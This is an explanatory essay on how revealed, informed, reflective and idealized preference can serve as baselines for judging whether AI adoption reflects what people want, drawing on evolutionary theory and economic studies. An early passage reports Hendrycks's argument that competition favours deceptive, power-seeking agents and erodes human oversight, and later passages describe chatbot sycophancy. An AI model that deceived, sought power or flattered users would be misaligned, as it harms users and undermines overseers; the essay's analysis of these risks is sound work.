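# Revealed, informed, reflective and idealized preference as baselines for judging AI adoption

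## Why does a claim about AI spreading need a separate account of what people want?

An AI system is adopted when people or organisations start or continue to use it. Some writers hold that competition between firms and between states determines which AI systems spread, whether or not people want them. Others reply that AI spreads because people choose it. Both groups rely on the phrase "what people want", which can mean at least four things: what a person picks (revealed preference), what the person would pick with correct beliefs about the relevant facts (informed preference), what the person approves of after thinking it over (reflective endorsement), or what an improved version of the person would want for them (idealized preference). These can differ, and when they do, whether people want the AI they are getting depends on which meaning is used.

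A selection claim is a claim that some AI systems or traits spread because of a competitive advantage that can differ from what people want. Judging whether the two differ requires a baseline, which is a standard of what people want that can be compared with adoption.

### Selected, bred or chosen

Later writers mostly argue about the version of the selection claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three because firms build different systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the successful ones.

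Hendrycks then imagines companies that give their AI agents goals with side-constraints. One company writes "don't break the law", and a less scrupulous one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has all the first agent's options and a few more, so it will generally do better, and agents like it will spread. Oversight erodes in a similar way. After an agent runs advertising campaigns for a year without needing a correction, the firm stops checking its work because checking takes time. The agents that spread tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Nobody in the story asked for those traits, but every early step is somebody's decision to adopt something.

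*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming that machines are selfish. It uses "alignment" for the degree to which any system, including a whole economy, satisfies what humans want. It argues that economies are fairly well aligned at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance through boycotts and strikes, and partly because economies need human workers, who spend their earnings on what they like. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payments for labor around 60%. If AI does the work, most of that money stops flowing to workers, and producers have less reason to follow human tastes. People might stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero.

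The argument contains two complaints that need different baselines. The first is that human choices will count for less. Revealed preference is enough to state this complaint, since an economist could measure how much spending humans still direct. The second is that markets already reward some outcomes that are bad for humans, and that AI will pursue those rewards harder. Kulveit and colleagues describe the preferences that drive the economy as the ones consumer behavior reveals. Revealed preference therefore has trouble distinguishing purchases that show the economy is serving people from purchases that reward it for harming them.

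The main philosophical reply is Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. Predicting traits, they argue, requires knowing whether selection is blind or directed by someone with foresight. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that test today's AI is domesticated, because developers decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. They think this remains true under market competition. Consumer preferences supply most of the selection pressure in a market, and they can favour safety, as they did in aviation, where airlines that neglected it lost passengers and sometimes went bankrupt. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral",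 copying themselves and competing without human supervision. They also warn that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army can breed for lethality.

In their paper, they write that firms face rivals better at satisfying consumer demand "(or just manipulating consumers into buying)". Whether rivals satisfy consumers or manipulate them makes little difference to the paper's question of whether AI will evolve a drive for dominance, because humans do the selecting either way. But it is central to whether people want the AI they adopt.

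*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in the open. The three worry, among other things, that platforms will select AI for engagement even where its developers selected for docility. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (May 2026) that humans still bred such an AI, for traits they value. Cigarette companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from the pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. Boudry also quotes the trio's question of "who was controlling whom" when humans bred sugar beet for more sucrose or cannabis for more THC, and regards it as an extension of familiar worries about addiction.

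This seems right as an account of where the harm comes from. But "humans" covers two parties in the cigarette case, the company and the smoker. The company got the trait it valued, but we cannot tell from the product's domestication whether the smoker got what they wanted. Boudry and Friederich did not need to answer that question, because they were disputing the prediction of selfish AI.

Other writers do not separate AI's spread from what people want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes AI as selected for being useful, "i.e. for satisfying the desires of its human users", and concludes that AI is the opposite of selfish. It then warns that chatbots confirm people in unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions, and it attributes cases of psychosis and suicide to this. Some of those people presumably liked the confirmation and kept using the chatbots because of it. Equating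 usefulness with satisfying desires makes it hard to ask whether selection satisfied these people's desires.

### The tautology objection in biology

Biologists and philosophers have faced a closely related problem. Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory as the survival of the fittest, and critics soon asked what "fittest" meant. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring, the slogan means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Karl Popper, in a passage that appears in Philosophy Now, complained of the theory's "tautological, or almost tautological character". Some biologists did define fitness this way. C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective at passing gametes to the next generation.

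*Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a recent article on the philosophy of fitness, lays out the objection in two premises: variation in fitness causes evolutionary outcomes, and fitness is a reproductive outcome. Together they imply that outcomes cause themselves, which is impossible.

The standard reply, due to Robert Brandon and to Susan Mills and John Beatty in the late 1970s, rejects the second premise. Fitness is a propensity, meaning a built-in tendency, like the fragility of a vase. A fragile vase may sit on a shelf for a century and never break. In the same way a fit animal may die young in a landslide and leave no offspring at all. In the simplest version of the definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* gives, *x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E* if

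$$P(x \text{ leaves more offspring than } y \text{ in } E) > 0.5$$

Brandon's original way of putting a number on the propensity was the expected number of offspring. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing* works through the case of a wildebeest with a 0.3 chance of no offspring, a 0.2 chance of one, a 0.3 chance of two and a 0.2 chance of three:

$$(0.3 \times 0) + (0.2 \times 1) + (0.3 \times 2) + (0.2 \times 3) = 1.4$$

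No wildebeest ever has 1.4 offspring, so the number clearly isn't a tally of what happened.

With AI too, a type can be the fittest long before it is the most common. In the mathematical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the type of AI best placed to grow may need many human generations to take over if it starts out rare or has only a small advantage. The mix of AI systems in use early on could therefore be a poor guide to what selection will eventually sustain.

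Most philosophers of biology have thought the propensity reply sufficient, but there are serious doubts. A critic can grant that fitness is a propensity and still object that if "fitter" means "likely to leave more descendants", the principle that fitter organisms will probably leave more descendants seems true by definition. On this view, the reply removes the circularity from the explanation but leaves the principle untestable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elliott Sober is willing to accept that the principle is a necessary truth but holds that it can still explain things.

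Defining fitness as the expected number of offspring also runs into exceptions. Suppose every organism of type A has two offspring each generation, while type B alternates between three and one. Both average two, but starting from a single individual, ten generations produce 1,024 of type A and 243 of type B. Brandon handled such cases by subtracting a correction term from the expected number, but conceded that nobody can specify the term before examining the particular case. This revives the threat of tautology, because a definition completed after seeing the results will fit any results. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing* replies that the correction was a mistake. The types were never equal, because populations grow by multiplication and the fair comparison therefore uses the geometric mean, which is 2 for type A and only about 1.73 for type B. If that is right, it removes one reason to doubt the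 propensity view, though *The structure of evolution by natural selection* lists the view's wide acceptance among six inadequate reasons for thinking the tautology debate resolved.

The difficulty that carries over best to AI is about measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two populations whose past offspring numbers suggest a fitness ratio of 7 to 3, but whose ratio in a new generation is 5 to 5. Chance may have affected the new generation, or the earlier 7 to 3 may itself have been luck. Offspring counts alone can't settle which, and older counts are open to the same doubt. Settling it requires evidence, independent of the counts, about why one type should do better, such as how its traits suit the environment. Defining fitness as a propensity makes it different in meaning from actual reproductive success, but telling the two apart in practice requires this independent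 evidence.

### The same argument about AI

Here is how the problem arises for AI.

1. The fittest AI system is the one that spreads most.
2. An AI system spreads when people choose it.
3. What people choose is what they want.
4. So the fittest AI system is the one that people want most.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines has to read "AI spreads against human wishes" as "people choose what they do not choose", which is false by definition. Like the slogan about survival, which was true by definition, it can be settled without any evidence. The optimist's claim that "AI spreads because people want it" is no more informative, because it now means "AI spreads because it spreads". That would be equally true of a chatbot that its users love and one that they curse but open anyway.

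The propensity reply fixes the first line. It defines fitness as a variant's capacity to spread in a given environment, as distinct from its having spread, and ties that capacity to features an observer can describe beforehand, such as a low price or a place on the phone's home screen. A prediction about what will spread can then turn out wrong. But by the third line, a system with a high capacity to attract choices still has a high capacity to satisfy wants. Biologists never faced this second problem, because nobody asks whether other animals wanted a trait to spread. For AI, we also need to define what people want separately from what they choose.

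The second line is also too hasty, because it does not specify which people it means. In Hendrycks's account, the choosers are mostly corporations and governments. A firm may install an agent that its employees detest, and we can describe that conflict while still assuming that everyone wants exactly what they choose. Revealed preference is therefore compatible with some selection claims, those in which one party's choice affects another. But it rules out the claim that a person freely adopts, for her own use, an AI system she does not want, so that claim needs a different baseline.

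A baseline gives the selection claim a definite meaning, which is that certain features make a system both more able to spread and worse by that baseline. A covariance formula from evolutionary biology can express this relation exactly. Whether any real AI system has such features is then an empirical question.

### One user and four baselines

In a hypothetical case, a woman who lives alone talks to a chatbot for about an hour every night before bed. Nobody makes her do it, but does she want to?

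Revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. If a woman could read a book or phone her brother but opens a chatbot instead, this baseline implies that she wants the chatbot conversation more than the other two. The method is attractive because it requires no theory of what is good for her. A stated preference, by contrast, is what a person claims to want when nothing depends on the answer. If she tells a survey that she would like to use the chatbot less, that is only weak evidence of what she wants, because she gives up nothing by saying so.

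Informed preference is what she would choose if she had correct beliefs about the relevant facts. Suppose she thinks the conversations help her sleep, when they make her sleep forty minutes less a night. Suppose she also takes the chatbot's praise of her plans for a candid opinion, when the system is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Her informed preference depends on whether she would still open the chatbot if she knew both of these facts.

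Even expert selectors are partly in her position. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that human-controlled breeding of AI can go wrong because, as systems grow more complex, evaluators can judge them only by outward behavior, so rare and catastrophic failures may escape their tests. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders worked that way for millennia without knowing any genetics. They may both be right, but in either case someone who picks a thing for its visible traits also gets the invisible ones, and picking it doesn't show that they wanted those.

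Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of their own choice or habit after thinking it over. The woman asks herself, with her phone in another room, whether she is glad to have this habit. She might know about the lost sleep and still approve, because that hour is the best part of her day. Or she might have no false beliefs and still wish she were someone who phoned her brother. Correcting her beliefs is therefore a different test from asking for her approval, and she could pass either one while failing the other.

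A person's idealized preference is what a hypothetical improved version of that person would want for them. For the lonely woman, this adviser would be someone like her who has all the facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning, can vividly picture how other evenings would feel, and is not lonely while deciding. The adviser might want the actual woman to join a choir, or to keep the chatbot, given what her evenings were like before it. Because the adviser is hypothetical, nobody can ask her which she would want.

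### Paternalism and unfalsifiability

A baseline can fail by being paternalistic, which means that it replaces a person's own judgment of what is good for them with someone else's. Suppose a researcher thinks that company from a machine is worthless, writes this opinion into an account of the "true" preferences of a woman who uses a chatbot for company, and concludes that she does not want it. This is paternalistic because the conclusion rests on the researcher's judgment instead of hers. If she looked at a record of her sleep and deleted the app, that decision would also go against her earlier behavior, but it would be her own. Idealized preference carries the greatest risk of paternalism because its judge is imaginary and somebody has to supply the judge's opinions.

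A baseline can also make claims about what people want unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. Revealed preference does this when someone uses it as a definition, because whatever the woman does with the chatbot then counts as what she wanted. A baseline far from her actual choices can have the same effect. Suppose a critic says that she would give up the chatbot if she were informed. She sees the sleep record and keeps using the chatbot. The critic answers that she hasn't really taken the record in. She thinks about it for a week and still doesn't stop, and now the critic says that a wiser version of her would. Her behavior never refutes the claim because the critic keeps changing what would refute it. Brandon's correction term could likewise fit any result as long as nobody had to write it down in advance.

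The informed and reflective baselines are exposed to both failures, though less badly, I would guess, than the extremes.

Someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how much thinking is enough, and a critic can let their own opinion shape either decision or keep revising it. Critics should therefore settle both beforehand. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot for an hour every night, and a critic claims she would cut that time by at least half if she knew what it does to her sleep. The claim is narrow and doesn't cover flattery or loneliness, but it leaves the judgment to her and can be proved wrong. It is false if she sees her sleep record and still talks to the chatbot for an hour every night a month later.

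## What does the fact that people choose AI show about what they want?

The economists who developed revealed preference wanted a theory that a few shopping receipts could refute, rather than just a definition of wanting. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand from what people buy at which prices, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get. His starting point was that a purchase carries information about what the buyer passed over.

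### How choices can contradict each other

Suppose a student buys help with her coursework, partly from a paid AI assistant and partly from a human tutor. At prices *p* she buys a bundle of hours *x*, when another bundle *y* would have cost no more:

$$p \cdot x \ge p \cdot y$$

She has then revealed a preference for *x* over *y*. Samuelson's condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never also reveals a preference for *y* over *x*, and her purchases over just two months can violate it.

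| Month | Assistant, per hour | Tutor, per hour | Hours she buys | What she pays | What the other month's bundle would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1 | $2 | 2 assistant, 4 tutor | $10 | $8 |
| April | $2 | $1 | 4 assistant, 2 tutor | $10 | $8 |

In March she could have had April's bundle for $8, but she paid $10 for a different one. In April she did the reverse. If she prefers more help to less, she can't have been indifferent between the two bundles. In March, the $2 she would have saved on April's bundle would have bought two more assistant hours, so she turned down a total of six assistant hours and two tutor hours. She must therefore rank March's bundle strictly above April's. The same reasoning applied to April puts April's bundle strictly above March's, which contradicts the first ranking.

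With three or more goods, contradictions can also run in a loop, where someone reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, although no two of the choices clash. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 what the absence of such loops amounts to. If a finite list of purchases contains none, then some utility function (a way of scoring bundles in which more is always better) gives every purchased bundle the top score among those the buyer could afford. If the list contains a loop, no such function exists. To check, look for a score *U* and a positive number *λ*, roughly the worth of an extra dollar, for each purchase, such that every pair of purchases *i* and *j* satisfies

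$$U_j \le U_i + \lambda_i \, (p_i \cdot x_j - p_i \cdot x_i)$$

For the student, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 both times:

$$U_{\text{April}} \le U_{\text{March}} - 2\lambda_{\text{March}}, \qquad U_{\text{March}} \le U_{\text{April}} - 2\lambda_{\text{April}}$$

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*March + *λ*April), which is impossible when both numbers are positive. In 1982, Hal Varian turned this into a test that a computer can run on ordinary spending records. Afriat also proposed a measure of how bad a contradiction is. The student scores 0.8 out of 1, because her contradiction disappears only if we ignore every alternative that cost 80% or more of what she spent.

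So revealed preference can be tested, but the test covers only the modest claim that a single stable ranking lies behind a person's choices. Even that test assumes that tastes stay the same over the period studied. The student, for example, may have had an exam in March and needed the tutor at any price. Anyone who defends the theory therefore has to state beforehand how long tastes should last.

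Passing the test is also limited evidence of what someone wants. A woman who talks to a chatbot every night before bed chooses consistently, so she would pass whether she treasures the habit or is sick of it. Varian showed that a few choices can fit many different preference rankings, as Ellis and Huang (2026) note in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. The test also needs prices that change, but most people pay nothing for their chatbot every month, so their choices provide very little data for it.

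### Beliefs, menus and duties

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices alone cannot reveal preferences, because they also depend on beliefs. Romeo kills himself when he could have run away with Juliet, but his choice doesn't reveal that he would rather die than live with her, since he thinks she is dead.

An observer can't tell from a person's choice to use a chatbot whether that person overestimates its accuracy. Suppose a man has a tax question, and the right answer is worth $100 to him. He can ask a chatbot for free, or spend an hour that he values at $20 reading the official guidance, which he is sure will give him the answer. He believes the chatbot is right 90% of the time, so he asks it, because asking is worth $90 to him and reading is worth $80. If the chatbot is really right 70% of the time, asking was worth only $70 and he made a mistake. But another man with the same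 question, who knows the true figure and values his hour at $40, would also ask, because asking is worth $70 to him and reading is worth $60. Software developers who refuse to work without AI could be like either man, depending on whether it speeds them up as much as they think.

Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that, in principle and under strong assumptions, an observer can use a person's choices among a rich enough set of bets to work out both what the person believes and what they want. Nobody has anything like that record of choices for chatbot users, so in practice the observer has to guess what people believe or ask them.

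Amartya Sen questioned the idea of consistency itself. In one of his examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to come in for tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine reverses his choice between tea and leaving, which breaks the usual consistency conditions. Yet he isn't confused, because he learned something about his host from the extra option. Similarly, an employee might accept her firm's AI note-taker when the alternative is no note-taker, but decline it when the firm also offers a version that scores her mood for her manager.

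Sen concluded that nobody can call a set of choices inconsistent without some idea of what the person was trying to do. The student's purchases, for example, contradict each other only because we assumed that she wants as much help as her money will buy. So an account of wants that was supposed to rely on choices alone also needs a view of the chooser's aims before we can use it to call those choices inconsistent.

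Sen's other well-known objection is that people sometimes choose out of commitment. A teacher who would love to hand her marking to an AI may still read every essay herself because she thinks she owes it to her students. An economist can reply that the teacher prefers meeting that obligation to having a free evening. This reply saves the theory by counting whatever moves a person to act as a preference, but then preferring something no longer shows that she would enjoy it or be better off with it. So some people avoid AI even though they would like to use it, and others use it because their team expects them to.

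### Who did the choosing?

A choice shows what someone prefers only among the options they had. If an employer requires staff to use AI, a worker's options are the job with AI or no job. By staying, she shows that she prefers the first, but not whether she would rather have the same job without AI. Her use of AI is much better evidence of her employer's preference than of her own, and a count of users combines the two.

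Such counts include many workers. In a March 2026 survey of US users, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that 48.6% used generative AI for their jobs. The question did not separate those who wanted to from those who had to. A quarter had a paid subscription, but this included subscriptions paid for by employers, so some subscribers may not have chosen to buy one.

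Products that switch AI on by default raise a related problem. Microsoft, for example, added its Copilot assistant to home subscriptions of Microsoft 365, the package that contains Word and Excel, and raised the yearly price of the Personal plan in Australia from A$109 to A$159. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft. It alleged that the company had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, when a "Classic" plan without Copilot was still on sale at the old price. Subscribers saw that plan only if they started to cancel.

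Two people who both renewed at A$159 look identical in Microsoft's accounts, but they can have revealed different preferences. One knew about the Classic plan, so she revealed that Copilot is worth at least A$50 a year to her. The other did not know about it, and revealed only that he would rather pay A$159 for Word, Excel and Copilot together than go without all three. He may never have opened Copilot, or may dislike it.

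Search engines offer a milder case. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. More people read these summaries than use chatbots, but people have to choose to open a chatbot, while the summaries appear automatically. The larger number is therefore weaker evidence that people want AI. It is still some evidence, because nobody has to read the summaries, and people who found them useless would presumably learn to scroll past. Use of a default is the strongest evidence of what people want when they know how to avoid it and can do so easily.

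### What Americans would take to give up chatbots

Because most people pay nothing for chatbots, sales figures can't show how much users value them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, tried to measure that value by asking users whether they would "give up access to all AI tools" for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no. The answers measure willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give something up. Willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get it, is usually lower. The researchers measured willingness to accept because their respondents already had access. They ran the survey in July 2025 with 1,491 users and again in March 2026 with 1,908.

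A yes or no to a single offer does not give anyone's exact price, so the researchers fitted a curve for the probability that a user accepts *p* dollars:

$$\Pr(\text{accept at } p) = \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)$$

Here Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and *α* and *β* are numbers estimated from the answers. The median valuation is the offer at which half would accept, exp(−*α*/*β*). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to the highest offer:

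$$\text{mean} = \int_0^{500} \left[\,1 - \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)\,\right] dp$$

To get a yearly total, the researchers multiplied the mean by the number of adult users, which they took from another team's estimate of adoption, and then by twelve. For 2026 that is

$$124.50 \times 115.33 \text{ million} \times 12 \approx 172.3 \text{ billion}$$

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
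| Median, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, and the median in a smaller December 2024 survey was 52 cents. So the typical user's valuation has risen steeply from almost nothing, but it is still about the price of lunch.

The mean valuation ($124.50) is far above the median ($11.40) because a minority of users gave very high valuations. In 2026, 12% of respondents refused even $500. The method counts each of them as worth exactly $500, so they contribute 0.12 × 500 = $60 to the mean, roughly half of it. If every user's valuation were equal to the median, the yearly total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The total could also be higher, because nobody knows what those 12% would have accepted. If their true price were $2,000, the mean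 would rise by $180 and the total would pass $400 billion.

The mean is still the right number for adding up value across a population, and a person who depends on a chatbot for her work or health may lose $500 a month without it. The statements "Americans get $172 billion a year out of AI" and "half of American users would give it up for a month for about $11" describe the same answers, but the second is closer to what people have in mind when they ask whether the public wants AI.

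The study asked about hypothetical choices, and nobody in it gave up a chatbot or received money for doing so. Brynjolfsson and colleagues class it as stated-preference research, name hypothetical bias as a concern and ask for a check against real choices. They also leave out harms such as "digital addiction", which would raise valuations, just as a smoker would want a lot of money to stop for a month. Workers had higher valuations than other users, but when a boss requires AI, part of the amount a worker asks for may be compensation for annoying the boss. The offer also removes only the respondent's access and lets everybody else keep theirs, which matters if people value AI partly because others have it.

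### Watching people and asking them

Many people in the industry would skip the surveys. In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, argued that asking people and watching them often give different results. He said American voters are in a panic about AI when asked, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI", for work, for skin complaints and for working out what to text back to an angry girlfriend. He thinks people express opinions heatedly and then behave more calmly and rationally. He infers that they love the technology, and expects what they do to prevail over what they say.

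People's choices are some evidence of what they want, since a person who comes back to a chatbot every day has at least spent her time on it. Polls are not always clearer, because their questions can be vague. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* repeated a well-known poll with 500 US adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they had different things in mind when they heard "AI".

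Polls about AI are gloomy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults interviewed in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. It is also an exaggeration to say that everyone uses AI. *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (TechSpot, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of adults use chatbots, while *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Many people who use AI do so only occasionally. In *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, Gabriel Weinberg (yegg, 2026), founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, notes that half of the young Americans in a Gallup survey used AI about once a month or less, including the 19% who never used it. The share who were angry about AI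 had risen from 22% to 31% in a year.

Even if everyone did use AI, watching them use it couldn't reveal whether they would slow its development for everybody, because no app gives them that choice. Labow's respondents answered a question about how fast AI is developing in the whole country, while Andreessen's examples are people using a tool for their own everyday tasks. A man can drive to work every day and still want fewer cars in his city. Of Andreessen's two methods, only asking people produces evidence about whether they want AI development slowed, though elections can provide some too.

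His argument works better against people's complaints about their own use, though the evidence is mixed. Rainie and Anderson found that most people described their experience of AI in generally positive terms, which fits his view. But 51% of users said they felt lazy at least some of the time when using it, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, McClain (2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally as well as for society. When someone uses a product daily but expects it to harm her, treating her use as her real opinion and dismissing her worry assumes the point in dispute.

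### Do choices predict better than descriptions?

Two experiments from 2026 directly compared people's choices with their words as evidence of what they want. Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf in similar pairs. The payment gave them a reason to write good instructions. The researchers then gave one agent the person's 13 choices and another only the written instructions. Both agents used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and predicted what that person would pick in 13 new pairs.

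The agent given a person's choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent given the person's written instructions and 65% for one given no information about the person. Two well-selected choices worked as well as the full instructions. When the researchers had Claude write instructions based on a person's choices, accuracy was 73%, which suggests that words can convey the information but people have trouble finding the right ones.

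The advantage of choices was largest for people whose choices fit standard theory worst. Some of the pairs tested for a pattern made famous by the economist Maurice Allais. A person offered either a sure prize or an 80% chance of a bigger one takes the sure prize. When the experimenter divides both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, the same person chooses the bigger prize. Under expected utility theory, people weigh each prize by its probability, so scaling both chances equally shouldn't change which option is better. Three quarters of the subjects showed at least one reversal of this general kind. People whose choices follow a more complicated rule probably find the rule harder to write down.

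Subjects varied a good deal around the average. Choices were the better guide for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. People could not tell which group they were in. When asked which agent should act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not reliably different from chance.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, compared what people say affects their desire for AI help with what they choose. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of imaginary emails and picked the one in each pair for which they would rather have AI draft a reply. The emails varied in urgency, effort, the sender's importance and whether the task was routine. When people ranked these four factors afterwards, they ranked urgency highest, but it had no overall relation to their picks. The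 effort of writing the reply mattered most. A rule that weighted the factors by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of the picks, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four equally and 61.3% for one with weights based on their choices.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong, because people ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The "behavior" was also a series of answers to specific hypothetical questions, and nobody got help with an actual email. Those answers are better evidence than one answer to a general question, and they should matter to a designer deciding when a drafting button should appear, but they are not observations of what people do.

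Both experiments are also limited because they count a prediction as correct when it matches what the person went on to choose. This is fair for lotteries, where few people wish they had different tastes. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in other settings, such as those where people give too much weight to the present. Their results show that AI developers already have to decide which kind of evidence a model should favor. When a model had both kinds and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 49%.

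In the same contest for the woman with the nightly chatbot, an agent that has seen a month of her evenings predicts that she will open the app tomorrow, and is almost certainly right. An agent that has read her note, "I want to phone my brother more", predicts a phone call and is wrong. Under this scoring, her note would count as a poor description of her preferences, even though it may accurately describe a preference she is failing to act on.

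## Would people choose differently if they knew what AI does for them?

The woman who means to phone her brother and opens the chatbot instead may know exactly what the chatbot does for her, but other people keep using a product because they are wrong about it. Economists can find out people's informed preferences fairly directly by giving them the facts and seeing whether they make the same choice again.

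Suppose a man pays $20 a month for an AI tool because he believes it saves him $25 worth of time. It really saves him $15 worth. If *p* is the price, *b̂* the benefit he believes in and *b* the benefit he gets, then

$$\hat{b} - p = 25 - 20 = 5, \qquad b - p = 15 - 20 = -5$$

His choice, taken at face value, suggests he gains $5 a month, but by the informed baseline he loses $5 a month and would cancel if he knew.

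Suppose a buyer thinks an AI tool is worth $25 to him when it is really worth $15. His mistake changes his decision only if the price is between those amounts. At $12 he would be right to buy it anyway, and at $30 he would not buy it despite his mistake. Similarly, overrating a free chatbot leads to a wrong decision only if its real benefits are smaller than the drawbacks the user overlooks, such as lost sleep or a skill he never learns. Evidence that people overrate free chatbots is therefore not enough to conclude that they would stop using them if they were better informed.

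### Light bulbs and aspirin

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, studied whether Americans bought incandescent light bulbs because they liked them or because they overlooked the electricity bill. A compact fluorescent bulb saved about $40 over its life, yet only 28% of compatible home sockets had one in 2010. In an online experiment with real stakes, people chose between the two kinds of bulb at a series of prices. The researchers then gave a random group information about energy costs, and people chose again.

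The information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescent, by $2.30 on average, and raised the fluorescent bulb's share at market prices by about 12 percentage points. But many people who had wanted incandescents would still pay substantially more for them. Several countries had banned incandescents, partly for the buyers' own good. Allcott and Taubinsky calculated that ignorance and inattention could justify a subsidy of about $3 for fluorescent bulbs, but not a ban on incandescents, because a ban would harm people who knew the facts and still wanted incandescents more than it would help everyone else.

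The informed baseline can avoid paternalism, as it did here, where the researchers supplied facts about electricity and left each buyer to decide how much they mattered compared with, say, the color of the light. The evidence can also count against a critic who claims that people would choose differently if they were informed. When Allcott and Taubinsky tried a similar experiment on shoppers in a home improvement chain, information had no statistically significant effect on what they bought. The shops may have been too distracting, or the uninformed shoppers may have had other sources of information.

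Researchers can study people who already know the facts instead of informing people themselves. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues did this with US shopping records in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015). In 2013 a hundred Bayer aspirins cost $6.29 on the website of the pharmacy chain CVS, while the chain's own version, with the same active ingredient and dose, cost $1.99. The average shopper chose national brands for 26% of headache remedy purchases, compared with 9% for pharmacists. In most food and drink categories the gap was much smaller, because even experts paid extra for brands.

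The comparison works only if pharmacists and everybody else would get the same benefit from a pill and differ only in what they know. Bronnenberg and colleagues made this more plausible by comparing people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter. They also checked that pharmacists knew more about medicines. Pharmacists correctly named 89% of the active ingredients they were asked about, compared with 59% for the average respondent.

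### Developers who thought AI made them faster

The best-known evidence that people misjudge what AI does for them comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude models.

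Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer would have guessed about 80 minutes with it, but it would have taken about 119.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody could see how long the same task would have taken the other way. Screen recordings suggest another reason the lost time was hard to notice. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output.

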